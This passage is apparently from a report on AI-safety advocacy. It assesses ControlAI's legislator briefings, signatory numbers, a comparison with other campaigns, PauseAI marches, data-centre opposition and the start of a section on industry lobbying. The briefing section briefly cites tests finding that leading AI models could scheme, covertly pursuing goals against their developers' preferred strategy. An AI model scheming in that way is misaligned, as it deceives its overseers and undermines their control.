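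Signatures, sponsorships, speeches and recorded votes are public, so researchers could follow both groups without tracking emails or relying on a survey that 2% of legislators answer. They would need to compare sponsorships and votes before inviting the second group, because it could no longer serve as a control after that.

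## Briefing legislators face to face

ControlAI has not published a trial of its briefings, but its staff and supporters have described them in detail. lgonza and a co-author, who evaluated the UK campaign in 2026, divide the campaign into five steps. ControlAI contacts legislators it does not know, briefs those who agree to meet, asks them to sign a statement, encourages signatories to speak publicly, and helps them act in Parliament, for instance by tabling an amendment. Each step requires more of legislators than the one before, and fewer of them take it.

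### Getting a meeting

In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez describes the first three steps from experience. As a policy advisor at ControlAI, she briefed more than 70 UK parliamentarians between late 2024 and mid-May 2025, usually with a colleague. Just over a third were MPs, a similar share sat in the House of Lords, and the rest came from the devolved legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. She also held eight meetings where only staff attended on the legislator's behalf.

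At first she looked for parliamentarians who already had an interest in AI, but this was slow and reached few people. She then wrote to others without an introduction, and more of them accepted than she had expected. When someone didn't answer, she wrote again, since a busy office tends to deal with whatever is at the top of its inbox. She says nobody was angry with her for persisting, and some thanked her. At the end of meetings, she tried to ask which colleagues might also be interested.

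ControlAI says it first contacted all UK lawmakers, but it doesn't say how many ignored or declined the offer of a briefing. By May 2026 it had held a little over 160 meetings, so perhaps one legislator in ten had met its staff. In the child maltreatment trial by Purtle and colleagues, only one in 400 asked to consult the researcher. ControlAI's persistence may explain much of the gap, because Purtle and colleagues sent only two emails.

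García Martínez thinks legislators accept because they have nobody else to ask. An MP usually has three to five staff, many of whom spend their time on constituents' problems, and some peers have no staff at all. She estimates that 80% to 85% of the parliamentarians she met were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using ChatGPT occasionally for simple tasks. One staff member told her it was "only good for chicken recipes".

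Congress seems to have a similar problem. Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap* quotes Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, who says staff come to him because their boss "wants to do something on AI" and has given them no other direction. Companies often fill the knowledge gap with briefings. Several MPs likewise told García Martínez that technology firms often lobbied them about AI's benefits and that it was refreshing to hear about the risks.

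### What happens in a briefing

A briefing lasts about 45 minutes. García Martínez advises against opening with the bare claim that AI poses an extinction risk, because the listener will probably ask "How so?" and an employee of a campaign group lacks the authority to give a convincing answer alone. She begins with the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence 2023 statement and shows the parliamentarian who signed it. She explains who Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are, and points out the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some parliamentarians notice Bill Gates on the list. She then admits that the names surprised her too, and asks what could be worrying the people who build the technology.

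Some parliamentarians suspect that chief executives exaggerate how powerful AI is in order to attract investors. García Martínez answers that scientists give the same warning, that Hinton left Google to speak about the risks, and that some employees were willing to give up millions of dollars in shares to do so. A sceptic could still discount the chief executives' warnings, but would need another reason to dismiss those of the scientists and former employees.

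She also quotes Peter Kyle, then the minister responsible for technology, who said in Munich in 2025 that losing control of advanced AI systems "would be catastrophic". An MP can repeat a minister's words without seeming to have adopted a campaign group's opinion.

García Martínez then explains how control could fail. She tells legislators that AI is "grown, not built", and that looking inside a system reveals little about how it works, because many people assume that an engineer must have programmed everything an AI system does. Without this step, talk of AI escaping human control can sound abrupt. She supports her explanation with tests by Apollo Research, a group that evaluates AI models, which found in 2024 that leading models could scheme, or covertly pursue a goal. She explains that to scheme, a machine only has to work out that its developer's preferred strategy is not the best way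 to reach its own goal. It does not have to be conscious or evil, as some listeners think.

She argues for regulation by analogy. Engineers must show that a bridge can carry several times its expected load, and drug companies must run trials before selling a medicine. If AI is comparably dangerous, its developers should also have to demonstrate safety first. A legislator could reject this by denying that AI is comparable or by arguing that the rules for other industries are too strict.

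The analogy supports licensing more directly than it supports a moratorium, because governments let companies build bridges once they have met the standard. It supports a ban only if nobody can meet the standard. ControlAI believes this is true of superintelligence, but a legislator can accept the analogy without sharing that belief.

Some objections rest on assumptions that a legislator has never had to defend. One parliamentarian said that a company's board would stop it from building anything unacceptably dangerous, because "that is what boards are for". García Martínez suggests asking whether boards always prevent harm. Other objections are defeatist. Some legislators ask how governments could manage something as powerful as AI when they can't even remove videos of suicides from the internet. She answers that nobody can uninvent a technology after its release, so governments have to act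 beforehand. This is a reason to act early, but it doesn't show that a government could enforce a ban.

A legislator who signs will have to explain the decision to colleagues and constituents, so García Martínez prefers a few memorable phrases to a detailed case. She brings newspaper articles, which parliamentarians often ask to keep, and polls. In a YouGov poll for ControlAI, 79% of UK respondents supported creating an AI regulator and 87% supported making developers prove that their systems are safe before release. Both results concern regulation, so even a briefing on extinction relies partly on public support for more modest measures.

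Her lessons come from experience, and nobody has tested them separately. She keeps about 80% of the pitch the same and experiments with the rest, often on staff, who ask more questions and say what they don't understand. She notices when a parliamentarian writes something down or stops paying attention. Because parliamentarians are polite, she gives more weight to what they do afterwards, such as signing or introducing a colleague. ControlAI could learn more by recording which version each legislator heard and comparing how many signed.

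Readers questioned her about this on the forum LessWrong, where she posts as leticiagarcia. She had expected Labour and Conservative politicians to respond differently, but found that a person's background, such as whether they had worked on regulation, mattered more than their party. A Conservative government set up what is now the AI Security Institute, and Labour kept it. When one reader asked why her post did not mention China, she said that the subject does come up, and that she considers a race to build a technology nobody understands neither desirable nor inevitable.

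### What the signatories agreed to

ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* has three short paragraphs. The first reports that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The second welcomes specialised AI in fields such as medicine, then warns that "Superintelligent AI systems would compromise national and global security". The third makes the request, stating that the UK can have AI's benefits and limit its risks by "delivering on its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems".

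The signatories therefore ask for binding regulation, not a moratorium or a ban. They also ask the government to do something it had already promised, so a Labour MP can sign without opposing her party's policy, and an opposition MP can sign to criticise the delay.

The wording on extinction is also careful, reporting only what other people have said, so a legislator who doubts that AI will kill anyone could sign it truthfully. García Martínez accurately writes that signatories "acknowledged the concern" about extinction. It would be wrong to say they all believe extinction is likely.

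ControlAI was already proposing much more than the statement contains. In her replies to readers in 2025, García Martínez described an independent regulator that would issue three kinds of licence. Developers would need one to train a model using more than 10²⁵ calculations in total. Cloud companies would need another if their computers could perform more than 10¹⁷ calculations a second, and a third would cover developers who build applications that make a licensed model more capable. The thresholds are far apart:

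10²⁵ ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10⁸ seconds, or a little over three years

A company at the second threshold would therefore have to run its computers for three years to train a model at the first. The licence would cover many firms that could not realistically train such a model alone, presumably so that developers couldn't avoid the rules by spreading the work among several suppliers. The regulator could also ban some things, including superintelligence and AI systems that improve themselves. Parliamentarians who signed the statement were not endorsing any of these details.

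ControlAI asks for more in other countries. The German version of its *Campaign Statement* calls for an international regime to prohibit the development of superintelligence. The text urges Canada to negotiate this regime, so ControlAI probably copied it from its Canadian campaign.

British signatories of the statement have since called for different policies. Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, went beyond the statement in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* (2026), arguing that the UK should lead efforts towards an international pause. Baroness Berger, who leads the campaign in the House of Lords, told Ahmed in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (2026) that success would mean both recognising superintelligence as a security threat, with guardrails, and "serious and significant investment" in Britain's own AI. Her two aims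 are compatible if the investment goes into systems well short of superintelligence, but a government could satisfy half of her definition by spending more on AI.

A better measure of the signatories' commitment came in September 2026, when more than 70 MPs and peers signed a letter asking the prime minister to support the superintelligence ban. The government declined, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). Members of devolved legislatures did not sign the letter, so its signatories should be compared with the 93 Westminster politicians who had signed the statement by May. If they all came from that group, about three-quarters of the 93 had moved from supporting regulation to supporting a ban. The true share is a little lower, because at least one of the letter's signatories, the broadcaster Floella Benjamin, was not on ControlAI's list in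 May.

That is a high proportion for a much stronger request, and it suggests that many of the original signatories had not signed just to be polite. But the letter came just after Coxon's resignation, so that news may have influenced some signatories more than a briefing they had received a year earlier.

### Signatures by date

García Martínez reports that about one in three of the legislators she had met by May 2025 signed when she asked them, although people had warned ControlAI that no legislator would sign such strong wording. The number of signatories kept growing, and Digital Watch's *UK lawmakers push for binding rules on advanced AI* reported more than 100 in December 2025. The latest totals are from the August 2026 version of ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI*.

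| Date | Briefings | Signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-May 2025 | More than 70 UK parliamentarians | About one in three of those briefed |
| December 2025 | Not given | More than 100 in the UK |
| March 2026 | 279 legislators in all countries, and more than 90 US congressional offices | More than 110 in the UK |
| 5 May 2026 | More than 160 meetings in the UK | 125 in the UK |
| August 2026 | More than 400 legislators in the US, UK, Canada and Germany | More than 125 in the UK and more than 30 in Canada |

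By May 2026, the share of legislators who signed after a meeting had risen to 48.5%, according to lgonza and the co-author. The figure excludes legislators who already supported the campaign before the meeting or who signed without a meeting.

If each of the 160 meetings was with one legislator who was not yet a supporter, a 48.5% signing rate would account for about 78 of the 125 signatures. The other 47 legislators must have signed in some other way, unless many of the meetings included several legislators. ControlAI attributes only five to ten signatures to constituents' emails. Introductions from colleagues may explain some of the others.

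The rise from a third to nearly a half could mean ControlAI became more persuasive. If about 23 of the first 70 legislators signed, then about 55 of the next 90 did, or roughly 60%. But some of the first 70 probably signed after García Martínez published her figure, which would make the later meetings look more successful than they were. Signing also gets easier as the list grows, because a cautious politician can see that a former defence secretary and a former AI minister have already signed.

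The Canadian figures are perhaps more surprising. One staff member met 100 legislators in about nine months, and by August more than 30 had signed. If they signed a call for prohibition, as the German text suggests, the share of Canadians who accepted a ban was about the same as the share of the first British group who accepted regulation. ControlAI had probably briefed more than 100 Canadians by August, which would make the Canadian share smaller. The break-in at Hugging Face may also have increased the number who signed.

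In the United States, ControlAI briefed 18 members of Congress and staff in over 90 offices in about nine months, with a little more than one full-time member of staff. It gives no number of American signatories. Miotti wrote in September 2026 that ControlAI had spent recent months sharing a draft bill with offices of both parties. *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, by Orpheus and hath, describes 50 to 70 earlier meetings that Orpheus held with congressional staff in May and June 2023 alone.

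### Comparison with eight other campaigns

ControlAI's supporters claim that its UK campaign is among the fastest and cheapest in recent British politics. To test this, lgonza and a co-author compared it with eight other campaigns, chosen to vary in method, size and cause. The annual rates in the table below are simple averages.

| Campaign | What it asked people to do | Who agreed | Period | Per year |
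|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Sign a statement on AI | 125 parliamentarians | 16 months | 94 |
| Zero Hour | Back a climate and nature bill | 192 MPs and 54 peers | About 5.5 years | 45 |
| People's Pledge | Back a referendum on EU membership | 87 MPs | About 12 months | 87 |
| The Big Ask (Friends of the Earth) | Sign a parliamentary motion for a climate law | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | 118 |
| Conservative Environment Network | Join a group with broad environmental principles | More than 130 MPs at its peak | 15 years | 9 |
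| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | Sign letters against net zero policies | About 50 MPs | About 3 years | 17 |
| Results UK | Join parliamentary groups on international development | More than 375 parliamentarians | 40 years | 9 |
| Palestine Solidarity Campaign | Sign an online pledge | 1,152 local councillors | About 2 months | Not comparable |
| Greenpeace | Pledge to vote with the climate in mind | 223,737 voters | About 12 months | Not comparable |

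The evaluators regard Zero Hour as the closest match to ControlAI, since it is also a small group that asks individual parliamentarians to back a specific position publicly. ControlAI recruited about twice as many people a year as Zero Hour (125 ÷ 16 × 12 ≈ 94), but its figure includes 32 members of devolved legislatures, whereas Zero Hour's includes only Westminster politicians. Without them, ControlAI's rate falls to about 70. Its 93 Westminster signatories were split almost equally between the two Houses, so it recruited about 46 MPs, or 35 a year. Zero Hour's 192 MPs also come to 35 a year.

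A campaign that needs votes in the House of Commons would care most about the last comparison, in which ControlAI has no lead. Peers can revise and delay bills, hold debates and lend a campaign their experience as former ministers, but they usually can't stop a government that has the support of MPs.

The claim about staff is also weaker than it looks. ControlAI had about three people working on Parliament and gained 31 signatories per person a year. Zero Hour had one or two and gained between 22 and 45 per person a year, so ControlAI's rate was near the middle of Zero Hour's range. However, Zero Hour had more than 75,000 registered supporters to put pressure on MPs, an advantage ControlAI lacked for most of its campaign.

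New campaigns may also appear to gain signatories faster because their averages cover a shorter period. The most sympathetic legislators tend to sign first, so an average over 16 months will probably be higher than one over five years. ControlAI gained about 100 signatories in its first year but at most 25 in the next five months, a rate of about 60 a year. It is hard to tell whether the rate fell further, because ControlAI's published totals can be out of date. Its website listed "over 125" in August 2026, but ControlAI was still advertising "100+" in June, a month after the true figure had reached 125.

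lgonza and the co-author argue that ControlAI began with none of the advantages its rivals had, such as founders inside Parliament, existing public support or famous backers. It did start with no parliamentary contacts, and superintelligence was a stranger subject in 2024 than climate change was in 2005. But its briefings depend on a list of Nobel laureates and company heads that the Center for AI Safety had already assembled. Polls had also found majorities for regulating AI, even if few voters thought about it often.

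The campaigns asked for different degrees of commitment. The evaluators rate the commitment ControlAI requested as high because the subject is unfamiliar and somewhat controversial. It is more demanding than joining a group with broad environmental principles. But Zero Hour asked MPs to back a particular bill, which leaves them less room to reinterpret their support later. Although ControlAI had a draft bill, its statement asked only for regulation that the government had already promised.

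The evaluators chose eight well-known and relatively successful campaigns, so ControlAI's place near the top is more impressive than it would be among obscure failures. But they picked the campaigns by hand, and a different selection might have produced a different ranking. They also acknowledge that signatures aren't the same as influence. The Big Ask led to the Climate Change Act of 2008, and the People's Pledge contributed to the EU referendum. Support can also shrink, as it did for the Conservative Environment Network, which fell from more than 130 MPs to 49 after the 2024 election.

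The 48.5% rate excludes legislators who refused a meeting, and they were probably already less worried about AI. If ControlAI briefed every MP, a much smaller share might sign. It is also unclear how many signatories would have reached similar views from the news. The evaluators reply that only British legislators had acknowledged extinction risk in such numbers, so ControlAI must have been the main cause. This comparison is good evidence that ControlAI caused the signatures, because legislators elsewhere had no such statement to sign, but it is weaker evidence that ControlAI changed what the signatories believed.

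lgonza and the co-author declare a conflict of interest. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, a volunteer group that works with ControlAI and that some of ControlAI's staff founded. ControlAI commented on a draft, and the figures for its campaign came from its own report, its website and conversations with its staff. The evaluators conclude that giving ControlAI more money would be among the most cost-effective ways to reduce the risk of extinction. They published their numbers so that others could check them, and the numbers support a more modest conclusion: a few people with no contacts recruited parliamentarians about as quickly as other successful campaigns did.

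### Whether to open with extinction

ControlAI's results seem to conflict with the message tests, in which extinction ranked last or nearly last at making the public want to act. Campaigners who prefer to open with everyday harms argue that legislators respond to organised voters, and that voters organise over things they can see, such as a data centre or a lost job. One reader of García Martínez's post made part of this argument, writing that legislators have so little time that they can hardly justify spending it on AI unless constituents are demanding action.

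Another reader argued that if a small group could win the legislators over in one meeting, industry lobbyists with more to offer could presumably win them back. A third replied that this would require parliamentarians to follow whoever reached them first. Most politicians are harder to lead than that, but a legislator who knew little about AI before a briefing has few reasons of her own to resist the next one. Pressure from constituents would give her a reason to resist even if she forgot the first briefing's argument.

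ControlAI argues for candour on moral and strategic grounds. García Martínez tells other campaigners that if they believe humanity could die out, "you are not doing anyone any favours by concealing that fact". A worldwide prohibition would also be expensive and difficult to enforce, and ControlAI argues that countries will accept the burden only if their leaders understand the danger. A minister who wanted to protect jobs could tax automation or pay for retraining, so she would have no obvious reason to negotiate a treaty with inspections and sanctions.

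The signatures show that legislators can hear about extinction from a campaign group and still sign its statement. They don't show whether opening with extinction works better or worse than opening with risks to jobs or children, because ControlAI has published no results for briefings that opened that way.

The two sides also differ less in practice than in principle. García Martínez avoids making the claim on her own authority and explains how AI works before describing how people might lose control of it. The statement balances its warning with praise for medical AI. Trippenbach and colleagues, by contrast, tested single sentences, so the public's low opinion of messages about extinction may partly be due to how short those messages were.

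One way to reconcile the evidence is to treat legislators and voters as different audiences. Legislators are responsible for national security, which gives them a reason to consider unlikely disasters that most people can leave to somebody else. They can also act alone. A worried MP can table an amendment that week, whereas a worried voter has to join a campaign and hope that thousands of others do the same. On this view, ControlAI should keep telling legislators about extinction while other groups talk to the public about jobs.

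Giving legislators and voters different messages works only if neither group sees the other's, but legislators read the newspapers and voters can look up what their MP has signed. An MP who supported a ban because of extinction risk would have to defend it to constituents who had heard only about jobs and might reasonably wonder why she was proposing a treaty on superintelligence. García Martínez prepares legislators for this by giving them phrases to repeat.

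Another objection concerns honesty. A campaigner who privately wants a ban to prevent extinction, but tells a legislator that its purpose is to save jobs, would mislead her about his motive and the ban's effects, even if everything he said about jobs were true. A ban on superintelligence would still let companies replace office workers with systems just below the threshold. If the legislator later discovered this, she might feel used and be less likely to trust the next warning.

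It is deceptive to ask for a ban while withholding the main reason for it, but the objection doesn't apply to everyone who mentions jobs first. A campaigner can care about both job losses and extinction, and a group that wants protection against layoffs can honestly give layoffs as its reason. It also isn't misleading to begin with something familiar and bring up extinction before making the request, as Engagious's August script did. Trippenbach and colleagues' strategy is harder to judge, because they would campaign openly for audits and safety tests while hoping that these would later help governments deal with catastrophic risks. A legislator who votes for audits would get what she voted for, but if the campaigners expect audits to lead to a moratorium, she may want to know that before she votes.

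ControlAI has a milder version of the same problem. It aims to prohibit superintelligence, but its British statement asks for binding regulation. Signatories could easily have learned of the aim, which ControlAI states openly elsewhere. The ambiguity is greater for people who see only the total number of supporters. At the top of its website in August 2026, ControlAI called for prohibiting superintelligence, and lower down it reported that more than 125 UK lawmakers supported its campaign. A visitor could conclude that all of them had endorsed a ban, when only a little over 70 had signed the September letter. Publishing separate totals for regulation and for a ban would prevent the confusion.

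## Constituent emails, protests and data-centre campaigns

A legislator who signs a statement after a briefing can easily drop the issue if no constituent mentions it, so campaigners organise emails, visits and marches. Opponents of data centres, which house the computers behind AI and most other online services, have won far more with similar methods.

### What 10,000 emails produced

ControlAI gives its supporters online tools for writing to politicians. About a quarter of the more than 200,000 people on its mailing list live in the UK, according to lgonza and the co-author, and these subscribers have sent over 10,000 emails. The evaluators estimate that the emails alone produced five to ten of the 125 signatures on ControlAI's statement, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails.

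If a prewritten email takes three minutes to send, the 1,000 to 2,000 emails needed for one signature take supporters 50 to 100 hours in total. ControlAI's three parliamentary staff gained 125 signatures in 16 months, which is about eight working days, or 60 hours, of staff time for each. On that assumption the two methods take similar amounts of time, but the supporters are unpaid. The estimate also leaves out indirect effects. If an email persuaded an MP to accept a briefing, the evaluators would probably have credited any resulting signature to the meeting.

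ControlAI's emails were also few for a mass campaign. If they all went to the 650 MPs, each MP received about 15. During The Big Ask, Friends of the Earth's campaign for a climate law, around 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, or about 300 for each MP. In support, 412 MPs signed a motion, roughly one for every 485 people who wrote. The letters were not the only reason for this support, because more than 100 organisations joined the campaign and MPs risk little by signing a motion. But an MP can ignore 15 emails more safely than 300 letters, so ControlAI might win more support per email if many more people wrote.

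In the United States, the environmental group Food & Water Watch has written a message in favour of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Supporters only have to add a name and address to send it to Congress. The message, in *Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, begins with an Anthropic researcher's estimate that AI has a greater than 10% chance of destroying humanity. The group then accuses the industry of "ruining communities and our environment with dirty AI data centers".

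The text misspells Anthropic twice and describes the bill as "to be introduced soon", although the introduction above it says the sponsors have already introduced the bill. Every copy will contain these errors unless supporters correct them. A staff member who notices them will know that the senders cared enough to fill in a form, but not whether they read what they sent. In the experiment by Kreps and Kriner, some legislators said they looked for signs that a letter came from a constituent. A sentence about the sender's own work or family would be harder to dismiss.

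### What volunteers learn to say

Torchbearer Community also trains volunteers to meet legislators in person, through a programme called Democracy in Practice. The *Meeting Cheat Sheet*, which refers volunteers to that programme, condenses García Martínez's approach into a 30-minute meeting. Volunteers spend two minutes on thanks and introductions, five on who is worried about AI, seven on how AI works and eight on solutions. The last eight minutes are for questions and the request.

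Much of the advice to volunteers is about manners, such as accepting a coffee and admitting when they don't know something. They are also told not to "lead with doom". They should not change their message for different audiences either, which would rule out telling one legislator that a ban is about jobs and another that it is about extinction.

The volunteers' request goes well beyond the statement that British parliamentarians signed. They ask American legislators to request a classified briefing from the intelligence services on AI risks, support a ban on superintelligence imposed through national security powers, and back an international treaty. A body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, would enforce the treaty by controlling the supply of AI chips.

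Some of the suggested answers are wrong or impossible to support. If a legislator says that experts disagree, volunteers are supposed to reply that experts disagree only about when the danger will arrive and whether the risk is nearer 10% or 50%, but Yann LeCun rejects the danger altogether. A staff member could quickly disprove the volunteer's claim, and the volunteer would lose credibility for the rest of the meeting. The sheet also includes the claim that AI's creators understand about 3% of it, though nobody knows how to measure this.

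lgonza and the co-author plan to study volunteers' meetings separately. That would help show whether the method works without ControlAI's experienced staff, who have had far more practice at answering objections than a constituent attending a first meeting.

### PauseAI's lobbying and marches

PauseAI's British branch has gained access to legislators without drawing large crowds. In August 2025 it published an open letter signed by 63 UK politicians, criticising Google DeepMind for breaking its safety commitments. The company had not let the AI Security Institute test Gemini 2.5 Pro before release. A couple of months after the letter, Google gave the institute early access to Gemini 3 Pro. The letter may have contributed, but Google could have had other reasons. PauseAI UK also proposed the parliamentary debate of December 2025 and drafted some of the speeches. Its budget is now about £100,000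 a year.

More than 300 people marched from OpenAI's London office to those of Google and Meta on 28 February 2026, according to PauseAI (2026), which called it its largest protest to that date and the largest march ever to focus specifically on AI. The marchers wanted the heads of AI companies to support a pause publicly, as Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had already done in principle. PauseAI organised the event with Pull the Plug, a new group that campaigns against harms from existing AI products. Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!* reports that marchers who were asked about a current dispute over AI had not been following it, though the reporter had expected them to bring it up, so the organisers had reached people beyond the usual followers of AI policy.

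PauseAI UK says that attendance at its protests has doubled about every seven months. At that rate, attendance would have grown from 300 in February to 600 by the end of September. Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* reports "hundreds" at a march later in the year, after the Hugging Face break-in, a figure too vague to confirm or refute the trend. PauseAI UK would eventually like 20 volunteers in every constituency to email their MP and ask for a joint meeting. That would take 13,000 people across 650 constituencies, more than 40 times as many as marched in February.

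Marches in San Francisco have been no larger. Over 200 people joined one organised by Stop the AI Race, according to Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation*. Only dozens marched on 17 September 2026, although OpenAI had by then disclosed six cases of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour by its models, according to Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (2026). The protesters asked the mayor and the city's Board of Supervisors to declare a local AI state of emergency. The city probably couldn't stop a company from training a model, but residents can reach its politicians more easily than they can reach Congress.

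A broader coalition held a national walkout on 20 October 2026 to demand an AI freeze. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists partners including Stop the AI Race, Food & Water Watch, the climate group Sunrise Movement and the union National Nurses United. In the San Francisco Bay Area, activists rallied outside OpenAI's headquarters, and organisers wanted Congress to regulate AI more carefully (KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026)).

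### Campaigns against data centres

Opponents of data centres have mobilised on a different scale. They held 142 protests in 42 US states over a single weekend in July 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the research firm Data Center Watch counted 396 active opposition groups at the end of 2025 and 833 by the end of March 2026. The firm's count for the second quarter was 843. This sudden slowdown suggests that some of the earlier increase may have come from finding groups that already existed.

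Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) attributes at least 75 blocked or delayed projects, worth about $130 billion, to local opposition in the first three months of the year. The figures for the next three months were 45 projects and $68 billion. TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed* (2026) gives $156 billion for the whole of 2025. Developers may still build the delayed projects, though headlines often describe all of them as blocked. Opposition may not be the only cause of a delay. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) also mentions limited power supplies and shortages of grid equipment.

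Data-centre moratoriums began locally, and St. Charles, Missouri, was one of the first American cities to pass one when it banned new data centres for a year in August 2025. By March 2026, legislators in at least 11 states had introduced bills for temporary bans, but no state had enacted one (KBIA, *Temporarily banning data centers draws interest from some state, local officials*, 2026). Data Center Watch counted proposals in 14 states in the first quarter of 2026, from both parties. By August, at least one city or county in most states had moved to pause construction, Aton reported in *Coming to a county near you* (2026). Most of these pauses were meant to give officials time to write rules.

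Two state legislatures have passed a moratorium, but the only one in force came from a governor's order.

| Measure | Data centres covered | Length | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maine, L.D. 307 | 20 megawatts or more | Until 1 November 2027 | Governor vetoed it on 24 April 2026 |
| New York, Responsible Data Center Development Act | More than 20 megawatts | One year | Legislature passed it on 4 June 2026; still on its way to the governor on 2 December |
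| New York, Executive Order 62 | 50 megawatts or more | One year | Governor signed it on 14 July 2026 |

Maine's governor, Janet Mills, objected that the bill did not exempt a project at Jay's former paper mill that would have brought jobs to the town (Mondaq's *Maine Could Ban New Data Centers*). New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, issued her narrower order instead of signing the legislature's bill (Mondaq's *Using Temporary Pauses To Develop Permanent Regulation*). Her office told reporters that the bill was complicated and that the state would lift the pause once it finished writing environmental standards (Reuters' *New York becomes the first state to impose data center moratorium* (2026)). Legislators and environmental groups were still pressing for the wider bill in December (Dalban's *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far Enough* (2026)).

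On 3 November 2026 voters chose new limits or requirements in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres (National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026)). The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban Them* (2026) describes local votes, not the statewide bans its headline suggests. Many of the measures applied only to sites above a threshold, such as 25 megawatts, or only for a limited period, such as 180 days. One of the strictest, in Kansas, imposed a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day.

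### Why a building is easier to stop than a training run

A developer usually needs permission to build a data centre. Opponents know where it would stand, who will decide and when the meeting is, and they can succeed if officials refuse permission or postpone the decision. An AI company doesn't need a council's permission to start training a model, so campaigners for an AI moratorium must first persuade a legislature to create a power to refuse, and then persuade whoever holds that power to use it.

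Residents can also see what a data centre would cost them, so they can object without accepting a prediction about superintelligence. Jamil Davis, who organises voters in northern Florida, said that people on the doorstep almost always brought up utility bills and data centres (Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026)). More than half of the November measures began with citizens' initiatives rather than elected officials.

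A town that refuses a data centre gives up relatively little. It may lose jobs and tax revenue, but its residents can still use every AI product on the market. A country that halted AI development would give up future products as well, and its legislators would have to defend that loss. Opponents of data centres can also lose in one county and win in the next, and Aton notes how complex it is for companies to lobby hundreds of local governments at once.

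Local governments' power to stop data centres has limits, though. Commissioners in Hood County, Texas, rejected a moratorium after a state senator threatened legal action and told them they had no authority to impose one, KBIA reports. Developers have challenged other moratoriums in court, and several local governments have withdrawn or replaced theirs. State law also protects many projects that already have approval.

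### Whether AI slows down or moves

Construction has kept growing despite the opposition. *August 2026 Data Center Report* (Guckes, 2026) put US spending on data-centre construction at $81.5 billion for the first half of 2026, more than the $72.5 billion for all of 2025. Worldwide, developers proposed 84 new sites of more than 100 megawatts in the same six months, and Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers 1H26* (2026) describes the number of proposals as still at historic levels.

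Data Center Watch counted $198 billion of projects as blocked or delayed in that half-year, more than twice the construction figure. The value of an announced project may include computers and later phases, and some of the delayed projects will go ahead, so the comparison does not show that opponents stopped most of the industry's plans.

Companies can also build elsewhere. Digital Realty, which operates data centres, told Reuters that New York's pause would probably push investment out of the state. Sid Jha, who runs the climate-risk company Arbol, made the same prediction in Higgins's *In New York, a data center moratorium sparks questions*. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, warned that companies might build overseas. The construction figures so far support industry's argument, though industry has an interest in making moratoriums look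 futile.

Moving still delays a developer, which may have to find land and a power connection again. A data centre typically takes 12 to 18 months to build, according to Axios. If enough places with spare electricity refuse data centres, companies will have less computing power than they planned for, or pay more for it. That may not slow the most advanced models much, because a leading AI company can outbid smaller firms for the remaining capacity, or use more of its own computers for training and fewer for customers. National Law Review reports that sites with approval and power are already becoming more valuable, which benefits the companies that have them.

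A data-centre moratorium therefore seems a weak way to slow frontier AI unless it covers a whole country, and even then existing sites could continue training. It also restricts data centres unrelated to frontier AI. If it sends construction abroad, it could make a later moratorium on AI development harder to enforce, because American inspectors would have no authority over those sites.

### Whether the two movements should work together

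One argument for campaigners against extinction risk to ally with opponents of data centres is that the campaign against data centres is larger. It has groups in 49 states and has changed local law, while extinction-risk protests can fill a street. Social Change Lab's trial found that environmental arguments made people much more willing to act than extinction arguments did. People who join over their electricity bills may come to distrust AI companies more generally and then listen to other warnings about them. PauseAI UK regards concern about risks such as job losses as a step towards concern about extinction.

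Senator Bernie Sanders's Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, introduced in March 2026, would stop construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law to protect the public from AI's dangers. The bill could serve both opponents of data centres, who would get a pause, and campaigners on extinction risk, who would gain leverage for safety legislation.

But the alliance could end quickly. A developer might satisfy residents by paying for its own power lines, using less water or moving the site away from houses. National Law Review advises developers to consider such measures. None of them makes an AI system easier to control, so people campaigning about extinction could help win a local fight and then lose their allies.

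Politicians could also offer a data-centre moratorium as a substitute for an AI moratorium, much as Ocasio-Cortez's office pointed to her data-centre bill when asked about halting AI. An alliance between the two movements might make this easier, because a legislator could vote for only one movement's demand and claim to have supported both.

Opposition to data centres crosses party lines, and Hunter Glenn, who helped organise the September march in San Francisco, argued that support for AI safety should as well. The October walkout's partners included many progressive groups, such as Women's March and Schools Drop ICE. Their members would add to the crowd, but a Republican who opposed a data centre in his district might be reluctant to join them.

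Working on a bill together carries less of this risk than merging the campaigns. Groups can support the same pause on construction while each publishes its own reasons, so a legislator who votes for it would know that some supporters want cheaper electricity and others want to stop superintelligence.

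## Industry messages, access to government and election money

Opponents of data centres usually win one county at a time, whereas Leading the Future, the AI industry's main political network, wants Congress to set light national rules that override state laws. So far it has mainly fought state safety laws. These require much less of companies than a moratorium would, so the network would presumably fight a moratorium harder.

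### A network run by campaign consultants

The network includes Think Big, a super PAC that supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. A nonprofit, Build American AI, runs advertisements about policy instead of candidates and does not have to name its donors. According to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda*, the nonprofit planned to spend at least $10 million on advertising in its first months.

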